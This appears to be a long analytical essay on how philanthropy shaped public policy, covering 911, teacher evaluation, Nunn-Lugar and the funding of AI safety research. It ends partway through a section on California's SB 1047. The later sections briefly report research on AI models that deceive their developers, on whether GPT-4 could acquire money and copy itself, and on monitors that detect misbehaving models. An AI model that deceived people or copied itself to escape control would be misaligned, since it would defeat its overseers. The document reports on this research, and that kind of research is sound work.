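In the mid-1960s undertakers ran at least half of America's ambulance services, sometimes using hearses. Soon after receiving about $1.2 billion in Johnson & Johnson shares, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation decided to help improve emergency care. In April 1973 it announced $15 million for regional emergency systems, and it chose 44 regions in 32 states and Puerto Rico. Each region received up to $400,000 for improvements such as training, central dispatching and radio links between ambulances and hospitals.

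The foundation was testing whether police, fire departments and hospitals in 44 very different places would agree to share one system. The medicine itself was not new, since David Boyd, a Chicago surgeon, had already organised a trauma system across Illinois, and Seattle had been training firefighters as paramedics since 1970. *The Regionalization of Emergency Medical Services* (Bernstein and Thomas, 1975) describes how eight towns north of Boston attempted to share a system with federal encouragement. It found that any one institution could block the whole plan, which suggests why a grant that depended on co-operation might help.

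In the regions the foundation funded, the share of residents who could call for help on a single number rose from 11% in 1973 to 95% in 1977. In the country as a whole, the share was only 25% in 1979. Ernie Smith's *In Case Of Emergency* (2017) takes these figures from a case study by Scott Kohler. The gap probably overstates the effect of the grants, because regions that applied for and won them were likely to be keener and better organised than the rest, and federal money was spreading at the same time.

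These figures also measure access to a phone number, not survival. *Effects of Efforts to Regionalize Emergency Medical Services* (Archibald, Chaiken and colleagues, 1984) evaluated seven of the 44 regions and also concentrated on organisation, dispatching, radio and training. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Emergency Medical Services* credits the foundation and the federal government together with saving "many thousands of lives". That is plausible, since ambulances with trained crews replaced vehicles that offered little more than transport, but we cannot tell from this claim how many of those lives the foundation saved.

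Federal support for emergency medical services began before the foundation's programme, which doesn't fit well with Kohler's description of the foundation's money as "the spur that encouraged subsequent federal support". The Department of Transportation had been buying ambulances and radios for states since the late 1960s. President Nixon raised the subject in his 1972 State of the Union message, and that year his administration put $16 million into demonstrations in five states, according to a timeline from HMP Global Learning Network. Congress passed an early version of the Emergency Medical Services Systems Act in the summer of 1973, which Nixon vetoed, and then passed the Act that November, only seven months after the foundation announced its programme.

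Federal spending under the Act came to more than $300 million, or 20 times the foundation's grant, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Emergency Medical Services* (2007). The national expansion would therefore almost certainly have happened without the foundation. The foundation probably brought better services to the regions it funded a few years sooner and gave officials elsewhere something to copy.

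The foundation deserves even less credit for the number itself, although Reich lists 911 among philanthropy's successes. The telephone company AT&T chose 911 in 1968, four years before the foundation became a national funder.

In 1981 Congress replaced the dedicated federal grants for emergency medicine with general health grants that states could spend as they liked, and most states spent the money on other things. Funding for emergency medicine fell sharply, and in many places the regional emergency systems broke up into local ones. But 911 had its own income from phone bill charges and local taxes, as Bridgespan's *911 Emergency Services* explains, and it kept spreading until it covered nearly everyone.

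### Paying and promoting better teachers

The Gates Foundation's effective-teaching initiative was evaluated much better than either of the older programmes. Economists had found that some teachers raise their pupils' test scores far more than others, yet most school districts rated nearly all teachers as satisfactory. The foundation thought schools could improve if they measured teaching properly and acted on the results.

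Starting in 2009–10, school districts in Tampa, Memphis and Pittsburgh, along with four charter school networks in California, gave each teacher a score based partly on lesson observations by trained observers and partly on how much pupils' test results had improved. The schools used the scores in decisions about hiring, training, tenure, dismissal and pay. The whole effort cost $575 million, of which the Gates Foundation paid about $200 million, according to Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?*

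The foundation also paid RAND and the American Institutes for Research to follow the schools for six years and compare them with similar schools outside the initiative. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) reported that the sites had built and used the scoring systems, some more fully than others. With minor exceptions, pupils did not do dramatically better in tests or drop out less often than pupils elsewhere. The initiative was also meant to give poor pupils from minority groups more access to effective teachers, but the researchers found no evidence that these pupils had greater access than others.

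EdSurge's *The Gates Foundation Spent $200M Trying to Improve Teacher Performance* (2018) quotes findings that ineffective teachers became more likely to leave in most sites, but effective ones were no more likely to stay, and new hires were no better than before. Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* argues that RAND's summary was too favourable, because many of the detailed results were zero or negative.

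By the time the report appeared, most states had adopted similar rules. In 2009 the Obama administration offered states a share of $4.35 billion through a contest called Race to the Top, which awarded points for tying teachers' evaluations to pupils' progress. The National Council on Teacher Quality, which campaigns for such policies, counted 15 states that required this in 2009 and 43 in 2015. Most of these states had changed their laws before anyone knew how pupils in the Gates-funded schools were doing.

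This rush also made the study harder to interpret. RAND noted in an interim report that states and districts were increasingly requiring similar teacher evaluations. If the comparison schools were evaluating their teachers too, the study could measure only what the Gates version added, and an initiative that worked could appear to have no effect.

A later study makes that explanation less likely. Joshua Bleiberg and four colleagues compared states that introduced their new rules in different years, and found in 2021 that on average the rules had no effect on pupils' test scores or on how far they went in school. The idea may still work under conditions that few states were willing to adopt. In Washington, D.C., where low evaluation scores could cost teachers their jobs and high ones brought large pay rises, Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff found that weak teachers either left or improved.

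The administration had its own reasons for wanting these rules, and states short of money in a recession had reasons to accept them, so something similar would probably have happened without the foundation. But the Gates Foundation helped. Its former staff held senior posts in the Education Department, and it paid for consultants to help states write their applications. Diane Ravitch objected to donors' power over schools partly because of this kind of influence.

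The foundation and governments eventually responded to the disappointing results. In 2017 Bill Gates said that his foundation would stop funding new projects based on teacher ratings. By 2019 the number of states requiring teacher evaluations to include pupils' progress had fallen to 34.

### Nunn, Lugar and the Soviet arsenal

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation despite its name, paid people to think about what happens to 30,000 nuclear weapons when the country that owns them falls apart, a problem no foundation could study with a trial. In its own account, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes a committee on nuclear danger led by McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser. Carnegie then funded a task force on preventing proliferation through the Brookings Institution.

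According to the Commonwealth Club, Carnegie was also the main funder of a group at Harvard and Stanford that spent 1990 and 1991 working out much of the later policy. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, and William Perry, a former Pentagon official at Stanford, led the group. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, took part in its discussions. This gave the researchers unusually good access to Congress, since Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee.

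In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it raised the question of who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. Several members of the Carnegie-funded group contributed to a report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, that set out where the weapons were and how control over them might break down. That autumn Nunn tried to get Congress to spend defence money on the problem. The proposal collapsed because few politicians wanted to be seen sending aid to Moscow during an American recession.

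David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, then brought Carter together with Nunn and Lugar. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* recounts that the senators invited colleagues to breakfast on 21 November, where Carter presented the report's findings. Four days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), a charity that Nunn later co-founded, says senators who disliked the politics "were won over on the substance". President Bush signed the law in December, about two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

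Congress let the Pentagon take the $400 million from its existing accounts instead of adding to the defence budget, and it kept funding the programme in later years. By 2012 American money had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all of theirs by the end of 1996, though diplomacy and security promises also contributed there. Critics objected that paying to dismantle Russia's weapons left Russia with more money for new ones. But even the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, which is hostile to the programme, acknowledges that firm opponents of foreign aid saw the point of the emergency effort.

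It is harder to judge whether Congress would have acted without Carnegie. According to the *Nunn-Lugar Report* from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard report, but almost certainly not as fast, and the delay could have left some nuclear material unsecured. Passing the bill early helped less than it could have because the Pentagon spent slowly, and most of the first $400 million was still uncommitted a year later. A better reason to think the timing mattered is that a bill to help Moscow had already failed once, and one would have been even harder to pass a few months later, in the election year of 1992.

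The grants also paid to train the people who carried out the policy. Perry and Carter joined the Pentagon in 1993, Perry as deputy secretary and Carter as the official responsible for the Nunn-Lugar programme. Both later became secretary of defence.

### After MacArthur

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation paid for some of the meetings at which Nunn and Lugar talked to experts, and it became one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons. Its *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's support for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. The foundation estimated that it was supplying roughly half of the private money in the field.

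In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", time-limited programmes with ambitious goals. This one aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stocks. The foundation had spent just over $100 million on it by 2020. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that the foundation made this decision because it "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time available.

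MacArthur left the nuclear field slowly, giving its grantees about three years' notice and a further $30 million in 52 grants. Its nuclear giving therefore fell from an average of about $17 million a year in 2015–2020 to about $10 million a year in the final phase. Part of the $30 million went to Harvard's Managing the Atom project, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and four other established organisations, and organisations previously involved in the strategy shared $2.6 million in final grants, according to the foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger, More Diverse Nuclear Field*. The foundation made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and closed the programme in 2024.

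Some newer donors had arrived by then, including clients of Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking adviser. Toma (2022) estimated that after allowing for them, the field would be short by about $5 million a year from 2024. This forecast covers only total funding, and a new donor may not want to support the same organisations. Toma pointed out that small, restricted grants don't allow the experiments that large multi-year commitments do. Grantees who spoke to *Inside Philanthropy* in early 2024 were grateful for how MacArthur had handled its departure, and said its staff had helped them look for other money. *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that some still expected the closures to cause problems.

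The timing was unlucky. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, four months before MacArthur made its last grant decisions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

MacArthur's reason for leaving would also have ruled out Carnegie's grants, because in 1988 nobody could have shown how a seminar on arms control would lead to a law that paid for dismantling Soviet missiles. Those grants succeeded because experts were already at work when an unexpected opportunity came. On the other hand, a foundation that accepts this argument can never leave the field, since a crisis might always be coming. MacArthur had funded the field for more than 30 years, and $17 million a year could do a lot of good elsewhere.

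### Adoption before evidence

| Programme | Sponsor in government | Evidence when the government acted | What the foundation did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Areas | Walter Heller | Six unfinished projects | Moved on to local development organisations |
| Emergency medicine | Congress and the Nixon administration | Working systems in Illinois and Seattle | Ended its grants after about four years |
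| Effective teaching | The Education Department | Studies of how much teachers differ | Published the evaluation and stopped |
| Nunn-Lugar | Senators Nunn and Lugar | Expert analysis | Kept funding nuclear work |

In all four cases, the government acted without waiting for a foundation to test the idea, although Reich expects governments to judge ideas after such tests. An assassination, a bill already moving through Congress, a recession and a coup each created a short period when officials wanted a policy and used what was ready. A foundation can't create these periods and can only make sure that somebody has done the work beforehand.

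The missing evidence mattered less for Nunn-Lugar and 911 than for community action and teacher scoring. It was clear without a trial that a stolen warhead is dangerous and that one emergency number is easier to remember than several. The doubts about those two policies were mostly about whether the people involved would co-operate, which governments could find out by trying. Community action and teacher scoring rested on theories about how people would behave, and such theories often turn out to be wrong. A powerful supporter in government can spread a mistaken idea of this kind to 600 cities as easily as a successful one.

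Even in a hurry, federal officials could have learned something about the effects of community action by starting it in 300 cities chosen by lottery and in the other 300 two years later. Researchers could have compared the two groups, and every city would still have received the programme. A foundation with influence over a minister could argue for a delay of this kind, although the minister would have to wait longer for half of the credit.

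Of the four programmes, only the teaching initiative faced a demanding test, though it also looks like the clearest failure. If the Gates Foundation had relied on the kind of evidence Ford had in 1964, it could have cited 43 states as proof of success. Instead, it paid for research that might prove it wrong and published the results, as policy R&D requires.

A foundation can leave a programme once someone else will pay for it. Phone customers took over the cost of 911, and the Pentagon took over the cost of dismantling missiles. But when a foundation stops paying independent experts on nuclear weapons, only another donor is likely to replace it. A government can hire its own analysts, but it is unlikely to pay outsiders for long to tell Congress that its nuclear policy is wrong.

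## Who pays for AI safety research

Independent researchers on AI risk depend on donors, as independent experts on nuclear weapons do, but funding for the AI researchers is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, about 20 times what the MacArthur Foundation used to spend on nuclear work in a year.

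### The first donors

The earliest funding for AI safety research came from individuals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which began in 2000 under another name, relied on gifts from people such as the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. A university computer scientist who wanted to study the same problems had almost nowhere to apply for grants.

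In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had co-founded, to run a research competition. Nearly 300 teams applied, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, mostly at universities. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, contributed $1.2 million. The average grant was only about $190,000, but the competition gave academics a way to work on AI safety without leaving their universities.

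Open Philanthropy then made larger grants to fewer places. In 2016 it gave $5.6 million to start a centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and now one of the companies whose systems most worry safety researchers. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a Georgetown University centre that advises policymakers on security and new technology.

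Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field reached $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

Coefficient is speeding up its grants because it thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because it expects other donors to bring much more money soon. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

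### The main funders

The table covers the main private funders of AI safety. Figures marked "Est." are estimated from partial public information. The other 2026 figures come from the funders' own plans.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million (est.) |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million (est.) |
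| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million (est.) | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million (est.) |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million (est.) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million (est.) | Unknown |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |

Longview mainly advises rich donors. Its 2026 figure is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies.

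These funders gave roughly $500 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some money passes through more than one funder, and some funders count promises while others count payments. Coefficient supplied about 70% of the 2025 total and should supply a little under 60% in 2026.

Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up research on alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend. It hopes to provide stronger grounds for confidence in an AI's alignment than current methods do.

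According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The two sides went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the sum at about four times what Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

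Coefficient's staff also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive people, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

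Quick approval is valuable if there is little time to prevent harm, but it leaves less time to find mistakes. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for preventing global catastrophes date from 2026, and its results will take years to judge.

### Public money

Britain quickly became one of the field's largest funders. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. The institute has put its budget at about £66 million a year, which would place it second in the table for 2025. Most of that pays for its own staff and tests, so outside researchers cannot apply for it.

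The UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund open to outside applicants, in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project has since grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees. Its public and private backers include the British and Canadian governments, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is roughly four times the project's £27 million.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy announced a joint $20 million programme for research on safe machine learning, and awarded $10.9 million in its first round. Open Philanthropy had already been funding the subject for eight years. The partnership let it use the agency's reviewers and reach academics who might never have applied to a private funder.

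Other governments have set up smaller programmes. In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. The same year Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, modelled on DARPA, began a £59 million programme that aimed to provide mathematical guarantees of how an AI system will behave. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the first year of the American AI safety institute, less than a single large grant from Coefficient.

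### What companies spend

The leading AI companies do not publish their safety budgets. They may well spend more on safety than all foundations combined, depending on what counts as safety. For example, a team that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice is doing safety work that customers also want.

Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, could be spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research. If one in 20 employees did this work and each cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $265 million, about as much as the OpenAI Foundation is likely to give for AI safety in 2026. Both the share of staff and the cost per person are guesses, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

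Companies can also change their internal spending plans. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that former staff said the team had never received close to the promised amount.

Companies give less to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies in late 2023. The fund totaled a little over $10 million. In its second round, it gave just over $5 million in total to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals.

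Anthropic's explanation of its spending fits the theory that companies fund research when they can keep some of the benefit. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that its safety and interpretability research, including work on how models reach their answers, belongs in-house because it has "for-profit value" as well as public benefits.

### Whether the pattern fits the three time horizons

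The history of AI safety funding mostly supports the idea that donors can look further ahead than governments. Private donors were supporting the research by the early 2000s, when few experts expected human-level AI soon. Governments began spending large sums only in 2023, after chatbots had become available to the public and ministers could see a problem.

Companies began supporting AI safety research earlier than one would expect if they cared only about short-term returns. Researchers at Google and OpenAI helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and DeepMind built up a safety team around the same time. Some of the companies' founders were worried about the technology they were building, and the companies needed systems that followed instructions. Their early spending is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have paid for research that benefited only the public.

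The early funding of AI safety research doesn't fit easily with the argument that endowed foundations are well suited to long-range work because they don't answer to customers or voters. Musk and Tallinn were living donors with strong views about AI, and Open Philanthropy worked for a couple who planned to give away their fortune during their lifetimes. The Carnegie, Ford and Rockefeller foundations had been independent in this way for decades but did little to start the field.

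In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and others created a $27 million fund for AI and the public interest, which concentrated on near-term problems such as unfair algorithms. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, jointly promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, jobs, education and culture. Little of that money seems likely to go to technical safety research. Foundations' independence allowed them to fund AI safety early, but those that did had donors who already believed in the cause.

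The field's time horizon has also shrunk. Coefficient set up a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, although most of its work also allows for longer timelines. Its grants to Redwood and Epoch run for two and three years. None of the large grants announced in 2026 resembles an 18-year cancer trial or the Rockefeller Foundation's 18 years of work in Mexico. A long project would be a poor choice if transformative AI does arrive within a few years, but if it takes longer, the field may have neglected work that needed a decade.

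Donors also cannot pay for every kind of experiment. Resolution will buy computing power for small and medium-sized experiments but says it plans "no large training runs". Training a model comparable to the best commercial ones could use up much of its grant. Independent researchers who want to study how dangerous behaviour develops while such a model is being trained must therefore get access from a company, which may have reasons to refuse.

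Other gaps persist because there are too few people to fill them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) asks potential founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a hundred more capable researchers would do more good than another $100 million, but would be harder for donors to provide.

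### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the company's board and owns 26% of its equity (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). They included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the filing. The figure is an estimate because the shares were not publicly traded.

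OpenAI's nonprofit foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.025% of its assets. A private foundation of that size would have to distribute about $8 billion a year, but OpenAI's has filed its tax returns as a public charity, which has no such minimum. The comparison is also a little harsh because the foundation took its new form only two months before the end of the year.

Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grant money went to AI safety. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, followed in 2026 by $9.5 million for health and journalism groups. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, announced in October 2026.

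The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in "AI resilience" and life sciences "in the years ahead", according to Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI as well as the safety of models. The foundation has not set a date for spending the $25 billion or said how it will divide the money. If it split the money evenly between the two areas and spent it over ten years, AI resilience would receive $1.25 billion a year, and only part of that would fund AI safety research.

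The foundation's early grants lean towards medicine. It announced $100 million for Alzheimer's disease and related work in April 2026, and in September it added more than $125 million for scientific data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). Zaremba put the first resilience grants, which the foundation was still finalising, at more than $130 million.

### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledges

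Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If they spread this over 20 years and earned 5% on what remained, they could give about $9 billion a year. That is five times what all the main private funders together expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, but the founders have not said how much they would give to AI safety.

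Separately, the company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $50 billion at that value. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion and the board added 2%, the fund would own 7%, worth $105 billion, which is more than double the original amount.

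The fund will be an LLC wholly owned by Anthropic, so the 5% payout rule for private foundations will not apply. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It suggests using them for large donations to charities, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers who lose out to AI. Because Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house, the fund may add little funding for independent AI safety research.

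Employees have made pledges too, and about half take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares. Anthropic matched early employees' gifts three to one. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund and the various pledges together cover about 20% of Anthropic's shares. That is about $300 billion at the listing valuation.

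### Promises and payments

A pledge goes through several steps before it pays a researcher's salary. An Anthropic employee might pledge shares, wait until the company allows transfers, and then move them into a donor-advised fund. They could stay there for years before a charity received any money and hired someone. News reports often value a new pledge as if the charity already had the cash.

| Source | Promised | Paid so far |
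|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for AI resilience and life sciences | $41 million in 2025 and hundreds of millions in 2026, for all purposes |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of shares, worth about $80 billion | None reported |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion | No total published |
| Anthropic's staff and company matches | About $76 billion | None reported |

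The amounts for Anthropic's fund, staff and matches come from a TechCrunch estimate cited in Faisal's *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation is further along. It approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

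Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modelled projection and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure, at least $37 billion, in a May 2026 blog post.

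The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion and the roughly $300 billion of Anthropic shares total about $467 billion. Donors would have to give away about 8.6% of that each year to reach $40 billion. American foundations pay out about 7% on average, which would come to $33 billion a year, and the 5% minimum would come to $23 billion. Other AI fortunes would add to these totals, so Berger's number is plausible if donors give somewhat faster than foundations usually do and share prices hold.

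They may not give that fast. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Berger's $40 billion a year also covers every cause. If donors gave 5% of it to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about as much as the main private funders already expect to give in 2026. Work on global health and poverty could easily receive far more.

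### Relying on one donor

AI safety groups have already lost a major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on AI and pandemics. On 10 November, while customers were trying to withdraw money from the FTX exchange, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

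Grantees still waiting for their money had little hope of getting it, and FTX's administrators could try to recover money already paid out and return it to the exchange's customers. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety group, decided to return its $1.25 million grant. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for help, but paused most new commitments in its long-term programmes because it now had many more requests and less money available.

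Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. AI safety groups have had limited opportunity to apply that lesson. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to raise money from others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research group with several backers, but they include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund many other groups.

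Moskovitz and Tuna have supported the field for more than a decade, and nothing suggests that their fortune rests on fraud. But if they had changed their priorities, the other funders in the table could not have replaced their 2025 AI safety grants even by doubling their own giving. New donors will probably reduce this dependence, and Berger says he does not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

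### Wealth tied to AI shares

Even with more donors, AI safety groups will remain exposed to a fall in share prices if the donors all own the same kind of shares. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Many of the expected new donors hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Stan therefore calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

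Company valuations can rise quickly. Dina (2026) notes in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that investors were offering to value Anthropic at $800 billion in April 2026, little more than half its value at listing. But AI shares fell sharply that autumn. An index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

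According to Faisal, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day before falling 13% on the second. The fall cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $17 billion, more than nine times what the main private funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. No grantee lost money that day, because the founders had not yet turned those shares into grants.

Owning AI shares can make sense for a donor who worries about AI. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a foundation may benefit from investing in companies whose activities it opposes, because it will then have more money when those companies are doing more harm. If AI progresses faster than expected, AI shares should rise, and donors who own them could pay for more safety research when it becomes more urgent.

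This protection fails if shares fall while AI keeps improving. The falls of late 2026 had much to do with borrowing costs and doubts about whether companies would earn back their spending, neither of which makes AI safer. A serious accident could be worse for funding because governments might respond by restricting AI companies, reducing the donors' wealth when researchers most need money to investigate.

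Donors can soften such falls by basing each year's grants on the average value of their assets over several years. Suppose a donor gives 10% of a three-year average, and the assets are worth $10 billion for two years before falling to $5 billion. Grants fall from $1 billion to about $830 million in the first year, rather than straight to $500 million. If the assets stay at $5 billion, grants still reach $500 million two years later, but charities have time to find other money.

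Selling shares early would give more protection, but it can mean missing large gains. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues invested about $500 million in Anthropic before FTX failed. The administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers. By the time Anthropic listed, the same shares would have been worth tens of billions.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. AI safety groups that want to grow next year may have to hire before they know how much those shares will be worth.

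## How grants for AI safety have reached public policy

Years before anyone became a billionaire donor through shares in AI companies, grants were funding work on AI that governments later used. Some went to evaluators, which test whether AI models can do dangerous things. Others went to research centres that studied chips and computing power, or to fellowships that placed AI specialists in government offices. Public records often show that people funded by these grants took part in a decision, but rarely that the decision would have been different without them.

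### Tests that companies and governments took up

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the small group that gave back its FTX grant, formed a team to test whether language models could act on their own. OpenAI let the team test early versions of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team found that the model could not acquire money and copy itself to another computer. At the end of 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit, METR. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from rich donors.

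The same team also proposed a kind of safety policy for AI companies. A developer would announce in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing safeguards, test for them regularly, and hold back any model that had them until the safeguards improved. The team described this approach in September 2023, and Anthropic published such a policy the same month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish one.

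METR says that many developers have "adopted policies built on this idea". The dates support this claim, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so companies would probably have published something without METR. METR more likely contributed the commitment to act when a test gave a particular result.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with donors' money, tests whether AI models deceive their developers and users. Within months, the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute was working with both Apollo and METR. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the two groups as outside testers of its models, alongside the British institute and its American counterpart. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the British institute using a METR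 dataset to check how reliably automated monitors detect misbehaving models.

METR now also receives public money, from the British institute and from the European Union's AI Office, which pays it for technical help. British ministers could easily have ignored the donor-funded groups, and they hired their own staff to write many of the tests. After ChatGPT, they would almost certainly have set up the institute even without the earlier grants, but it would have started with fewer people who had ever run such a test.

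### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire an auditor every year and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue developers if they broke the rules and a disaster followed. One of the bill's official backers was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that had received more than $9 million from Open Philanthropy.

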